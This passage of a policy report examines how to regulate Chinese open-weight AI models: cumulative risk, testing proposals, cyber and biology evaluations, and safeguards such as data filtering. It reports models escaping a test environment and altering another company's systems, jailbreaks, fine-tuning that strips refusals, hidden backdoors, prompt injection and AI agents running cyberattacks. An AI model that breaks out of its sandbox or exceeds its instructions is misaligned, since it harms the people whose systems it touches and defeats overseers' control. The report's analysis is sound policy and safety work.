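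Supporters of open models still cite that reasoning, but the situation has changed. NTIA's examples of open developers included Meta, Google and Mistral but no Chinese company. Washington could require an audit from Meta far more easily than from Moonshot. The lag between closed and open models, which NTIA wanted to track, also gives the government time to prepare, because a new ability usually appears in a closed model first. That lag is currently roughly three months, or perhaps six or seven for cyber abilities.

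The monitoring is patchy. CAISI has tested some Chinese models, but the administration's voluntary safety review of 2026 apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy. NTIA's advice made sense as a whole, and a government that neither restricts models nor monitors them closely has followed only the easier half. NTIA also saw that, even with better monitoring, proof of a danger might come only after a model's release, when it is too late to recall it.

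### When every step looks small

A deeper objection is that each release becomes one of the "existing tools" against which people judge the next, so every release in a long series can look harmless while the total danger grows a great deal.

Suppose an amateur has a 10% chance of carrying out some attack with today's tools, and regulators accept any release that adds less than three percentage points. Ten models are released, each adding two points. Regulators accept all ten, and the amateur's chance rises to 30%. If R₀ is the risk at the start and Rₙ the risk after the nth release, the marginal risk of that release is Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. These marginal risks add up to Rₙ − R₀, so the total risk can rise to certainty however small each one is.

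The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. The panel says companies or regulators should first set a fixed threshold for the total risk they will tolerate. They can then assess how much risk each release adds and how close it brings the world to that threshold. This approach is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' six steps, which allow comparisons with baselines other than the present.

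Closed models make the problem worse. If a company releases a closed model with a new ability, the developer of an open model can say three months later that the ability already exists. But the closed model came with safeguards that an open copy lacks, so the two aren't equivalent even if they score the same on every test. Open release also raises the baseline permanently, because no government can recall the weights.

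One reply is that defences improve too. As models get better at finding security flaws in software, defenders use them to fix those flaws, so the total risk may rise more slowly than the models' abilities, or even fall. This is plausible for software, but Amodei's example suggests it would be rash to rely on defences keeping up in biology.

The right baseline depends on the decision. An American official considering whether to ban a Chinese model that is already public should use today's baseline and ask what the ban would change, given that everyone else can still download the model. By that measure, a ban usually looks ineffective. The cumulative threshold matters to whoever decides whether to publish the next model, which for the strongest open-weight models means Chinese developers and the Chinese government.

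## The case for testing every model, whatever its origin

The third view is that governments should judge each model by its test results. Its supporters would not bar a model for being Chinese or exempt one for being open. Two essays on the website Just Security argued for this view in August 2026, but they lead to quite different policies.

### Two versions of the idea

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) proposes that companies be allowed to offer a model in the United States only if it passes tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Chinese companies such as Moonshot would face the same tests as American ones such as Meta. A model that passed could stay on the market unless later testing found a flaw. The article considers it protectionist to call Chinese open-weight models too risky while sparing American ones, and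 proposes sending complaints about distillation to the US agency that investigates unfair imports.

CNAS, in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also wants to test models before restricting them, partly because a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. But its tests would measure different things: how easily users can trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, how easily instructions hidden in a document can take control of it (prompt injection), and whether it has backdoors or "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Any model that met the standard would count as safe, wherever it came from, but CNAS expects that "no Chinese model would come close".

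The Commerce Department would then use the results to justify restrictions. CNAS offers two precedents, both based on nationality. In 2024 the department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help Russian intelligence. In January 2025 it banned a category of connected-car technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

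The two plans differ on what happens to a Chinese model that passes. The first lets American companies use it. Under the second, Commerce could still bar it because of who made it, and either way CNAS would try to weaken its developer through chip controls and sanctions. This puts CNAS closer to the House chairmen than its talk of neutral standards suggests. A buyer may reasonably care about a model's ideology, but ideology has little to do with whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

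Dario Amodei's statement for Anthropic is closer to the first plan. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and use testing to determine whether openness adds to the danger. The heads of the big laboratories disagree about who should do the testing. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision, modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

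### One model, from release to a hosting company's decision

Neither essay explains in much detail how this would work for a file that anyone can download. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) goes further and proposes that an industry body write the rules for developers, while a federal supervisor built around CAISI sets the rules for open-weight models.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model called Heron on a Monday, and an American cloud company wants to offer it by Friday.

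Someone first has to decide whether Heron is powerful enough to need testing. Thomas would start with models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models now meet. He concedes that this measures the size of the training run rather than ability, and wants a test of ability to replace it eventually. The flaw matters for Chinese models because developers who are short of chips have a strong reason to get more ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

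Suppose Heron is above it. Thomas thinks the developer of an open-weight model has no incentive to comply, so he would put the duty on the American companies that deploy it. To keep them from repeating the same work, the supervisor could test open models at public expense and keep a registry of those it has cleared. The cloud company doesn't find Heron in the registry, so it has to wait.

Testers can download Heron like anyone else, so they can start without the developer's help, but they need machines to run it on. In early 2026 CAISI was looking for companies that could quickly set up newly released open-weight models for its evaluations, according to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) proposes that the government publish results within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. That deadline is ambitious but not absurd. CAISI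 tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week, although the results went unpublished for months, and it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI in days.

Deciding what to measure is harder. On a closed service, a model that could help design a pathogen but reliably refuses might be acceptable. Heron's users can remove its refusals, so passing a test of only the published version would mean little. Testers need to know what the model can do without refusals, which neither essay addresses.

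There is also no agreed definition of failure. One attempt, the July draft of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill's sponsors have since revised it. Under the draft, a developer had done enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed that risk, which is a matter of judgement rather than a test score.

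The draft also had a useful answer to the "boiling frog" problem. It disregarded information only if people could already get it from sources other than AI models, so a developer couldn't excuse a model's dangerous answers by pointing out that an earlier model gave them too.

Suppose Heron fails its test because it is very good at breaking into power companies' networks. Thomas would let the cloud company propose a fix and pay for a retest. If the fixed version passes, the company could offer it after attesting, under penalty, that it hasn't fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or add dangerous abilities. If no fix works, American companies would not be allowed to deploy Heron, but thousands of people already have the file, and their copies would still work.

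MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail testing would also remove their download pages from Hugging Face, but not the copies on private machines or abroad. Thomas accepts that any such scheme covers companies better than individuals, but replies that companies account for most of the use and much of the risk. Rules that mainly cover companies would do little to stop attackers, who would ignore them, but more to prevent accidents. MacCarthy notes that, according to cybersecurity researchers, Kimi K3 escaped its test environment. A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous in the hands of ordinary business users, whom the rules can reach.

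### Derivatives

A pass applies only to the version the testers ran. If an insurer fine-tunes Heron to handle claims, it has made a new model that nobody has tested. Roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face now have a Chinese base, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts Qwen's share of new derivatives at about 40%. Qwen already has 200,000 derivatives, and a single team that spent three days on each would need more than 1,600 years to test them all.

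Regulators may not recognise that one model is derived from another. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* recounts.

Thomas's attestation is one answer, but it relies on companies knowing what their fine-tuning did, and they might weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Red Lines* lists how well a Chinese model's ideological alignment survives fine-tuning as a question that still needs research.

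The draft FRONTIER Act added the computing used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so a derivative of a very large model could count as a frontier model. But the bill's main duties applied only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, which excluded nearly everyone who makes derivatives. Some supporters of regulation think these developers should be exempt. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that a new regulator should not cover startups that use someone else's model or researchers who experiment with open ones.

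MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right that a safeguard can still be worth having if determined people can remove it, but the comparison with closed models is weak because a closed provider can monitor its customers and cut them off.

A stronger answer would be to test the original Heron model after removing its refusals and fine-tuning it for harm, as a capable attacker would. If it still gave little help with a biological weapon, most cheap derivatives probably wouldn't give much help either. This test would miss a derivative whose maker spent heavily on adding a dangerous skill, but few people can afford that.

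For supporters of open models, the drawback is that an open-weight model might then fail at a level of ability where a closed one passed, because the closed model's filters and monitoring would count in its favour. Such a rule would treat models from every country alike but would favour closed models over open ones. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt that model from testing. There is a case for testing it more strictly if nobody can withdraw it after release.

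### Guidelines that nobody has to follow

CNAS would begin without new legislation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, can already issue testing guidelines but can't make them binding. CNAS argues that other institutions can. NIST's advice on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information began as guidance, and defence contracts now require contractors to follow it. CNAS expects cloud companies to adopt a testing standard first, to satisfy large customers and auditors, and expects federal buyers to follow. *Red Lines* adds that a host should disclose its test results before it offers a model, so that customers can compare providers.

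The hosts' record so far is discouraging. According to CNAS, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft's documentation now warns that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves testing to customers. A voluntary standard gives a host little reason to start testing if it can already sell access to a cheap model without doing so. A federal purchasing rule would help, but only with hosts that want government business. Thomas's proposed legal duty on hosts would cover the rest, but Congress would have to enact it.

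CNAS's plan also depends on the government publishing what it finds. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI was publishing again by July, but customers can't rely on results that officials may decide to withhold. Money is a smaller obstacle, since CNAS estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation, including regular tests of Chinese models.

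### Objections from both sides

People who favour restriction doubt that passing a test is enough to show a model is safe. CNAS says testers can measure backdoors, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has good reason to doubt ordinary evaluations, because a backdoor is hard to find without its trigger. Tests can justify rejecting a model, but they can't show that it is safe to use in a power grid.

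The Trump administration, whose voluntary programme leaves out open-weight models, objects to mandatory testing of any kind. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was adopted, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. His objection is fair when applied to writing particular tests into law, but much weaker when applied to a body that can change its tests as models improve.

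Others worry about who would run that body. Axios reports that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than would OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have the lawyers and government contacts. The Washington Examiner article notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI equivalent might begin with a handful of laboratories. Those laboratories mostly sell closed models, so they would help write the tests that competitors offering free models must pass.

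Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board, according to Fortune (2026). Thomas proposes a stronger safeguard, giving independent members a majority and leaving the rules for open-weight models to the government supervisor.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) also raise a scientific objection in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. The three warn that models soon outgrow the standard tests, that testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a one-time certificate is useless for a system that keeps changing. They would instead certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring.

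Their first two points apply to Heron as much as to any model. The third applies less, because a downloaded file doesn't change and testers can return to it whenever they have a better test. Testers also don't need the developer's permission, whereas Nguyen and colleagues complain that each company decides who gets access to its closed models. But their remedy doesn't suit Heron at all, because its developer's processes are in China and nobody monitors the copies.

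### Testing before release depends on Beijing

Testers need access to a model before the public gets it, or even a perfect test would come too late. Hassabis wants laboratories to share models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A Chinese developer would share an open-weight model early only if it agreed to do so or its government required it.

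MacCarthy thinks the United States could gain leverage by making safety tests a condition of access to its market. Thomas thinks open-weight developers have no incentive to comply. They may each be right about different developers. Moonshot, whose licence lets it bargain with K3's large hosts, could lose money if American hosts dropped the model, while a developer that gives its model away under a permissive licence has less to lose. CNAS worries that customers might never see the terms Moonshot negotiates, but a host could also use the negotiation to demand test results.

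Supporters also point out that China can hardly object to the principle, since it already requires developers, foreign or domestic, to submit AI models for review before offering them to the public. The comparison is only partly right, because companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Sheehan also thinks Beijing has the machinery to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks fairly smoothly once it sees them as a comparable threat. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, suggests that China could set up a similar safety regime or rely on the American one.

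In the long run, Thomas favours a proposal from Google under which each country would test its own companies' models and accept the other's approvals, which would take a good deal of trust. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because China has an interest in preventing them too. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China is less hopeful. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open release, but judging by its handling of COVID-19, she thinks it would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

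## How much open release adds to cyber and biological misuse

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government AI testing bodies, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They tested only the model's ability to break into software and networks. Researchers now know a fair amount about how much open models could help hackers, but much less about how much they would help someone make a biological weapon.

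### The joint test of Kimi K3

Most large programs contain security flaws. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into access or control, and writing exploits has long been a job for specialists. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a copy of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. Making the program crash earns some credit, and the top grade is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target and so take it over.

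The second test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest without human help.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
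| Steps completed in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The second row probably matters most to an attacker, because full control means a break-in rather than the nuisance a crash usually causes.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, since one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

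A real network would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its designers had deliberately left. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work. The testers ran only a few benchmarks because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

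The test may also make K3 look less dangerous than it is, because the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so an attacker might get more help from K3 than from a much stronger model whose safeguards keep blocking the request.

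How much risk an open release adds depends on how easily people can already misuse closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak after learning of it, but until then K3 adds less risk.

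### GLM-5.2 and CAISI's scale

CAISI gave GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before K3, a longer examination. It downloaded the weights, ran them on cloud servers and compared the model with four others on nine benchmarks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

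To compare models that took different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. If θ and δ are in CAISI's points, the chance that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(θ − δ)/400))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) becomes about 91% (10 to 1), a 10% chance becomes about 53%, and a 1% chance becomes about 9%. The probability itself rises roughly tenfold only on tasks the weaker model almost always fails, although The Decoder describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in probability.

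A single score for cyber ability also doesn't show how models differ between skills. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 similar scores on ExploitBench, 41% and 38%, but GPT-5.5 led 71% to 48% on a set of hacking puzzles. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and 39% on the puzzles. In the joint assessment two weeks later, it scored 24% on ExploitBench, so a difference of two or three points probably means little.

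CAISI then tested which requests GLM-5.2 would refuse, using the model as Z.ai had released it. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests written by the testers, even when they tried well-known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks. Honest security researchers also write exploits for known flaws, and those tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, which an attacker can easily leave out too.

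GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, The Next Web reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it. CAISI's distinction between openly malicious requests and technical tasks may explain why its results differed so much from SaferAI's. It also suggests that a single refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the requests were worded.

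### How far behind in cyber

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks, the hardest of which call for more than ten years' experience, and on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the network attack. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

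The testers warned that they couldn't tell from GLM-5.2's results whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. That is close to the 57.2% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though CAISI used its own version of the test. GLM-5.3 also beat the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on another benchmark, which measures how well models find known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

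Z.ai itself said that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and checking flaws than at exploiting them deeply or carrying out a complete attack. This is fairly good for defenders, who mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month cyber lag was for the same model, so it could lead on one benchmark and still trail by half a year on an index that combines several.

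The Decoder suggests that K3 is weak in cyber because of Anthropic's filters. American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and since the filters block advanced hacking requests, there would have been few good hacking answers to copy. If this is right, filters on closed models could slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones. But GLM-5.3 suggests that the effect wouldn't last long. Axios reports that Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, while KrASIA reports that the company calls the skills "emergent", a by-product of broader training. Either way, Z.ai got the improvement without changing the base model, and could do so without copying hacking answers from an American model.

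### What attackers have done so far

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers mostly rely on programs that companies use to test their own defences. These programs direct groups of AI agents to probe a network, and several are free to download. The agents need a language model to work, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, attackers often use an open model or buy access to a model from an illegal reseller. The security company Infrawatch has counted 8,105 machines running these programs, though some may belong to people testing their own systems.

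Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that some victims temporarily lost services and that attackers got into the systems of others. The attackers were looking for weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked login details and badly configured servers, rather than finding new flaws. A patient human could have found the same weaknesses. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* cites the centre's warning that a weakness unnoticed for years may now be found within minutes.

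This is added harm, but it is difficult to say how much of it comes from open weights. If every open model vanished, some attackers would turn to the resellers. They would depend on accounts that OpenAI or Anthropic could find and close, and they would probably pay more. At the developers' listed prices, UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much worse at hacking than the other two. But someone who wants to try default passwords on thousands of companies may care more about the price than about whether the model can complete the last few steps of a difficult attack.

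According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models for their own intelligence work instead of building models from scratch. A closed provider would be unlikely to allow this, so access to the weights makes a clear difference here. Russia could develop its own models, but at much greater cost. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports, however, that the NCSC expects states and criminals to use AI mainly to expand tactics they already have.

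AI-run attacks can also be clumsy. In a ransomware case uncovered by the security company Sysdig, an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. One of Sysdig's specialists thought a person with no ransomware skills could carry out such an attack. But another analyst noticed that the agent may have made up the bitcoin address for payment, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

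### Who has the hardware

Kimi K3's size might seem to keep it away from ordinary criminals. NVIDIA lists its published format as MXFP4, in which each weight takes up 4 bits, or half a byte. The memory for the weights alone is therefore

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights would need ten chips. The actual file is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because the format stores extra scaling numbers and not every part of the model uses 4 bits. It needs at least twelve chips. Servers usually hold eight, so in practice someone would use two servers, with sixteen chips in total, which leaves some memory for the text the model is working on.

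The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce this requirement by much. Moonshot AI's model documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion weights as active at each step, less than 4% of the total. This saves a lot of computation, but the next step may use different weights, so the machine has to keep all of them available. A lone attacker has only one user to serve and can tolerate slow answers, so they need far less hardware than a company with many customers. For that larger use, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Thunder Compute, a cloud provider.

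These requirements rule out running K3 at full size on a home computer, but the hardware can be rented. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers. If a data-centre chip costs $3 an hour, sixteen cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day, which is more than a teenager can afford but very little for a ransomware gang. Renting leaves records, and a cloud company can check who its customers are and cut them off, although it usually can't see what they ask a model they run privately. Some hosts abroad may not check their customers at all.

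An attacker can also choose a smaller model. Z.ai published the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits each, they would fit on two H200 chips. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, home users gain an ability some months later than companies do because of their hardware. The delay has little effect on states, and the attacks the NCSC described don't require a model as strong as K3.

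### Biology

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. A language model can supply some of the knowledge and perhaps some advice when an experiment fails. Researchers can't safely test the whole process, so they mostly test what relevant information models contain and whether the models provide it when asked.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, so a wrong answer would have counted as compliance. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in dual-use biology, which can be applied to both medicine and weapons. SaferAI judged the model to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on its cyber and biology tasks.

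An independent 2026 safety evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 supports the same conclusion. It compared K2.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the frontier models when K2.5 came out in January. According to Lawfare, the evaluation found that K2.5 "performs competitively on structured cyber security tasks" but was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. It raised more concern about biology and chemistry, where K2.5 had similar dual-use abilities to the two American models and refused far fewer requests about weapons.

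These results show that the Chinese models are less cautious than American ones, but not that an amateur with GLM-5.2 would get further in a laboratory than one with a search engine and a textbook. To find that out, researchers would have to give people harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty and compare those who have the model with those who don't.

Refusal rates also matter less for an open-weight model, since users can remove the refusals. It is more important to assess what knowledge the model contains and whether a developer can keep the most dangerous knowledge out of it.

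### Safeguards that might survive a download

Trained refusals are easy to remove because of how developers add them. A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training. Later training trains it to refuse certain requests but mostly leaves that knowledge in place, so further training can bring the old behaviour back. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but others have consistently undone them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights.

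In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of risky biology out of models by filtering their training data. They used a language model to list telling terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two and were kept. In one version, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checked the flagged documents in the specialised data used late in training and restored the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the models.

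Researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on text with risky biology filtered out, and one on the full text for comparison. The filtered models did much worse on questions about risky biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing biology, as an attacker might. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or pieces of text, which is more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

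A serious weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous facts it wasn't trained on if someone pastes them into the prompt or lets it search the web. Adding another kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the combinations the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents. Someone who already has the right documents needs less help, though, so filtering would still hinder a beginner who doesn't know what to look for.

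Filtering might also work less well on larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a model that size might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn. As a sensible precaution, the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to weapons, but this is an indirect test. Developers also have to filter the data before training begins, so the method can't help with models already released.

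Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. Developers can remove information on how to make a virus spread more easily without making a model worse at programming, but they can hardly do the same with information on how programs fail. Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score through post-training alone, so a company that filtered its pretraining data might still produce a model that is good at hacking.

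In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran the kind of worst-case test that the hypothetical Heron would need. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the result still fell short of o3, its own closed model. The altered version was at most slightly better at biology than other open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and comparing each new model only with existing ones can let the total risk grow through a series of small increases.

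Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments and the company strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic instead have a standing requirement that organisations register to use the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A two-week delay is long enough for partners to find some flaws in their own software, or for a developer to discover that it shouldn't release a model at all, but it doesn't restrict use of the model after the weights are released.

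### What a few months are worth to defenders

The lag lets defenders use the best models before attackers have open ones of similar ability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how much a well-organised company can do in that time. Anthropic worked with Mozilla's engineers and used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla classed 14 of them as highly severe. Mozilla later got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

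But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it reveals the flaw to everyone else. Attackers can compare the old code with the new and build an exploit for machines that haven't updated. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight without help. By October an open model could do similar work. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The lag between closed and open models therefore does little to protect users who update slowly, because attackers can start from each new patch.

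The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Many organisations are far from meeting that standard. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn thinks the leading models can find and fix the flaws in time, and that the hard part is getting the fixes onto people's machines.

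Defenders will soon face stronger open models. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every run they completed. The network has modern protections and no deliberately planted attack route. A typical run with the better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reports that the British AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

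The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards, as anyone could with an open model of the same ability. If the cyber lag stays at six or seven months, such a model will be available to download around mid-2027.

Six months is probably enough for a large software company to fix many of the worst flaws in its products, provided it gets early access to the best models and can update its users automatically. It is far too short for a hospital or water company that has to replace equipment it can't patch, so these organisations need to start replacing it before an open model matches the best closed ones. A few months help much less in biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years.

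## Whether the models carry backdoors, censorship or data risks

A Chinese model installed by a company might send confidential data to China, follow a secret instruction to cause harm, slant its answers in favour of the Chinese government, or obey an attacker's instructions hidden in an email. These risks have different causes, though politicians often mention them together. Running the model on the company's own machines addresses some of them, and fine-tuning helps with others.

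| Worry | Does self-hosting remove it? | Does fine-tuning remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Yes, if the machine can't send data out | No |
| Planted behaviour | No, but isolation limits the damage | Not reliably |
| Censorship and slant | Only what filters on the developer's servers add | Partly |
| Hijacking by hostile text | No, but isolation limits the damage | Perhaps partly |

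### Where the data goes

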